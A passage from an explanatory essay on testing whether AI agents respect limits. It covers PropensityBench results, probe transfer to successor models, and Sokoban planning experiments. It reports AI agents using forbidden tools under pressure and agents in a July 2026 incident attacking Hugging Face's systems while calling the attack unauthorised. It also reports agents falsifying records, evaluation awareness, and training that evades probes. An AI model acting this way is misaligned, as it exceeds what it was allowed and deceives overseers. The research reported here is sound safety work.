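The last row covers a limit in the goal, a trained block, and an agent that is waiting for a better opportunity. Rewording the task can reveal a trained block, but telling the other two apart requires evidence of what the agent expects the edit to cause, such as whether it expects someone to notice.

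### A behavioural version of the test

Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) ran something close to the behavioural half of this test in *PropensityBench*. They gave language models simulated tools for dangerous work that the models could not do unaided, in areas such as hacking and biological weapons. In each of 979 scenarios, they told the models that a permitted tool and a forbidden tool would both complete the task, and described the harm the forbidden tool would do.

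The permitted tool always returned an error, and the model was told that this was not its fault. If the model didn't use the forbidden tool, it received up to 12 increasingly urgent messages, for instance about a deadline or a loss of funding. The score was the share of scenarios in which it used the forbidden tool at any point.

Before any of these messages, OpenAI's o3 used the forbidden tool in about 2% of scenarios, and the small open model Qwen 3 8B used it in about 58%. Over full runs, all the models averaged 46.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79.0%.

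Some of the increase may come from the extra rounds rather than from pressure. A full run gave the model 13 rounds in which to use the forbidden tool, while the baseline gave it one. A model with a constant 4% chance of using the tool per round would use it at least once in 1 − 0.96¹³, or about 41%, of full runs, even if the messages had no effect. The team reports that many models used the tool soon after the messages began, which a constant rate would not explain. But a control with 13 rounds and no pressure would have shown how much the messages added.

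The broken tool also meant that the models had to choose between using a forbidden tool and leaving the task unfinished. This is a reasonable thing to test, but it doesn't show what a model would do if both tools worked.

Giving the forbidden tools harmless-sounding names raised o4-mini's score from 15.8% to 59.3%, although the tools did the same things and came with the same warnings. Much of its restraint therefore depended on the names, as one would expect of a trained block.

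Sehwag and colleagues did not examine activations, so their results can't show whether a model that didn't use the forbidden tool had considered using it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the science of measuring such tendencies "nascent", and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) proposes a mathematical model that covers both tendencies and abilities.

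### Agents that described a limit and went past it

When asked, the models in PropensityBench identified the forbidden tools as unsafe more than 99% of the time on average, but many used them anyway. Something similar happened outside a simulation in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents, with some of their usual safeguards reduced, could break into practice targets. Agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

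OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes from the agents' private reasoning. One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, then added "Yet goal solution". Over the following days, the agents extended the attack.

Researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and from Redwood Research investigated separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents often wrote that they were doing something outside their task. Some expressed ethical doubts, but these "very rarely limited their behavior". The investigators studied this question by running AI classifiers on samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts. They found no agent that concluded that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task.

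The incident also resembles the test above, because one agent supplied an ability to the others. About 20% of the agents on the message board were taking part in the attack before one of them demonstrated a working method. The share then rose quickly to more than 90%. The lack of a method seems to have been the main obstacle for many of these agents. However, this was not a controlled comparison, because the agents were also sending one another requests and encouragement.

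Both reports describe what the agents wrote and did, not their activations. Still, if an agent wrote that an action was unauthorised, it is reasonable to infer that it also represented the action that way. A probe for "outside the task" might well have given a high reading just before such an agent joined the attack. So a tester who found the same reading in the coding agent could not conclude that it would stay in its folder.

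An online commentary on the incident, *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me about the gap*, suggests checking whether the strength of the representation predicts which agents stop, whether this holds for other wording and tasks, and whether changing the representation changes what the agents do. The commentary draws on an experiment with a small network that adds three-digit numbers. Probes could read the digits of the answer perfectly, but some of the mechanisms that seemed to produce those digits failed when tested on new sums.

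### What could go wrong with the test

A capable agent may notice that someone has just given it a new folder, a new tool and a convenient plan, and suspect a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) also found that probes can detect some awareness of being tested. A tester can steer against that awareness. The matched option also helps if suspicion makes the agent equally cautious about both edits, because both rates fall and the gap between them stays roughly the same. But an agent that suspects a test of its limits will be more cautious about the outside edit, and the comparison can't correct for that.

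Going past the limit is more informative than staying within it. The agents in the July incident knew they were being evaluated, but this didn't restrain them. Many wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify the record. An agent's beliefs about a test can change its behaviour in ways the tester hasn't planned for.

A second difficulty is that a worked plan can look like a recommendation. According to OpenAI, the agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. One agent wrote that it should not harm real systems without authorisation, and paused. Another then told it to proceed within six minutes. If the coding agent edits the outside file after reading a plan for doing so, it may be doing what it thinks the tester wants.

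The tester can reduce this effect by presenting the plan as one of several, saying that nobody has endorsed it, and giving an equally detailed plan for the inside edit. The tester can also supply no plan and instead steer the agent's belief about what it can do, as with the pump's maximum. If the agent makes the same choice either way, the plan's wording probably isn't responsible.

Imposing a plan on a network doesn't always change what it pursues. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, edited a network's activations to make it follow worse plans. When they stopped, the network in most cases formed a better plan and followed it. A supplied plan influences a language model much more easily than a Sokoban network, but the tester could adapt the method by withdrawing the plan halfway through and seeing whether the agent carries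 on.

If a limit has never come up, there may also be no settled answer to reveal. The agent may first evaluate the outside edit during the test, and small differences in the prompt may then determine the result. If its choices vary a lot across versions of the test, the safest conclusion is that training did not settle the matter.

Ability borrowed from a tool raises a different problem, because an agent that had learned the skill itself might behave differently. A tool that does everything in one step leaves the agent with a single decision, whereas an agent using a learned skill would go through many steps and could stop at any of them. More importantly, the training that teaches a skill can also change what the agent tends to do. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the July incident. It thinks that rewarding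 this behaviour may have made the model more inclined to use similar techniques later.

The tester could train a copy of the agent to work in many folders, on tasks where this is allowed, and repeat the test at intervals during training. Such training would be closer to how a future version would gain the ability, though a trained copy is still poor evidence about the original.

### Would a reading hold for a more capable successor?

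Suppose steering confirms that some direction in the activations keeps the agent in its folder, and the developer then trains the agent further. The finding remains useful only if the direction can still be read in the new version and still affects what the agent does.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tests whether probes trained on a base model still work on its successors. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Alarming words appeared in both the harmful and the harmless training prompts, such as questions about killing a person and killing a computer process. He then applied the probes, unchanged, to two successors of each model. One was a chat model, and the other had been trained on reasoning written by a stronger model (distillation).

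The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. If rotation were the only change, and the two classes formed equal round clouds, an old probe would keep this share of the separation between them:

share kept = cos(angle of rotation)

At 35 degrees, that is 82%, but the probes kept 88–98% on the distilled models, probably because some of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's direction, where it doesn't affect the reading. AUROCs started between 0.88 and 0.93 and changed by at most 0.027. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt began with "How", rotated by similar amounts under distillation, so the rotation was not specific to harmfulness.

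This is encouraging, but the threshold was less stable than the ranking. On a second set of prompts, the probes wrongly flagged 29–42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and 38–68% when applied to the distilled models. Tsatsos also didn't measure behaviour, so the results don't show that the direction had the same effects in the successors, or any effects at all.

Some evidence suggests that effects can change. Tsatsos cites a 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues in which the way a model computes refusals depended on how it was trained, and some training methods produced a distinct mechanism. Earlier work on models with hidden triggers found that directions carried over between models with the same base but not between models with different bases. A successor built on a new base would therefore probably need new probes, and a limit the system has never reached provides no examples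 for training them.

Deliberate pressure on a representation can move it much further. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers trained a model against probes and refitted the probes as training went on. The probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees, where the cosine is 0, so a tester could learn almost nothing from the original direction. Ordinary training might have a weaker form of this effect if a limit started to reduce reward. While the agent can't reach the limit, a tendency to respect it doesn't reduce its reward. Once the agent can reach it, every task that would go faster outside the folder adds training pressure against that tendency.

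New tendencies can also appear. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) states that unsafe ones tend to emerge unpredictably as models scale. Checking that an old direction persists would not detect them.

#### Larger boards in Sokoban

Some representations still work far outside the conditions they were trained on. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their Sokoban network only on 10-by-10 boards with four boxes. The full network can't process a larger board because its last part takes a fixed number of inputs, but the part that forms plans can, since the kernels that extend and prune paths apply the same weights at every square. The team therefore replaced the last part with probes that read the next move at each square, and combined their readings to choose a move.

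This version, whose planning part was not retrained, solved 64 of 484 levels in which both sides of the board were longer than 10 squares, and 221 of 486 levels within the original size. The largest levels it solved had three to four times the area of the training levels and three to four times as many boxes.

The network still had a sharp limit. On simple zigzag boards, it solved every level up to 15 by 15 squares and failed from 16 by 16 onwards, however much extra time it had. Its success on smaller boards did not indicate that it would fail on larger ones.

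These results are about planning and are not evidence about restraint. The goal is the same on large boards as on small ones, and pushing a box onto a target is still worth doing. The network never had to reject a plan that would have worked, so the larger boards tested only whether it could still find one. Taufeeque and colleagues also did not find a representation of each plan's value, which might have shown a reason to reject a workable plan.

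A version with painted squares could test restraint. Researchers would train the network to avoid crossing paint on small boards, where the detour adds at most a few moves, then give it large boards where crossing would save fifty moves. If it still took the detour, they could check whether the same activations were responsible as on the small boards. They could then continue training on the large boards, with no penalty for crossing, and see whether the avoidance disappeared before or after the activations changed.
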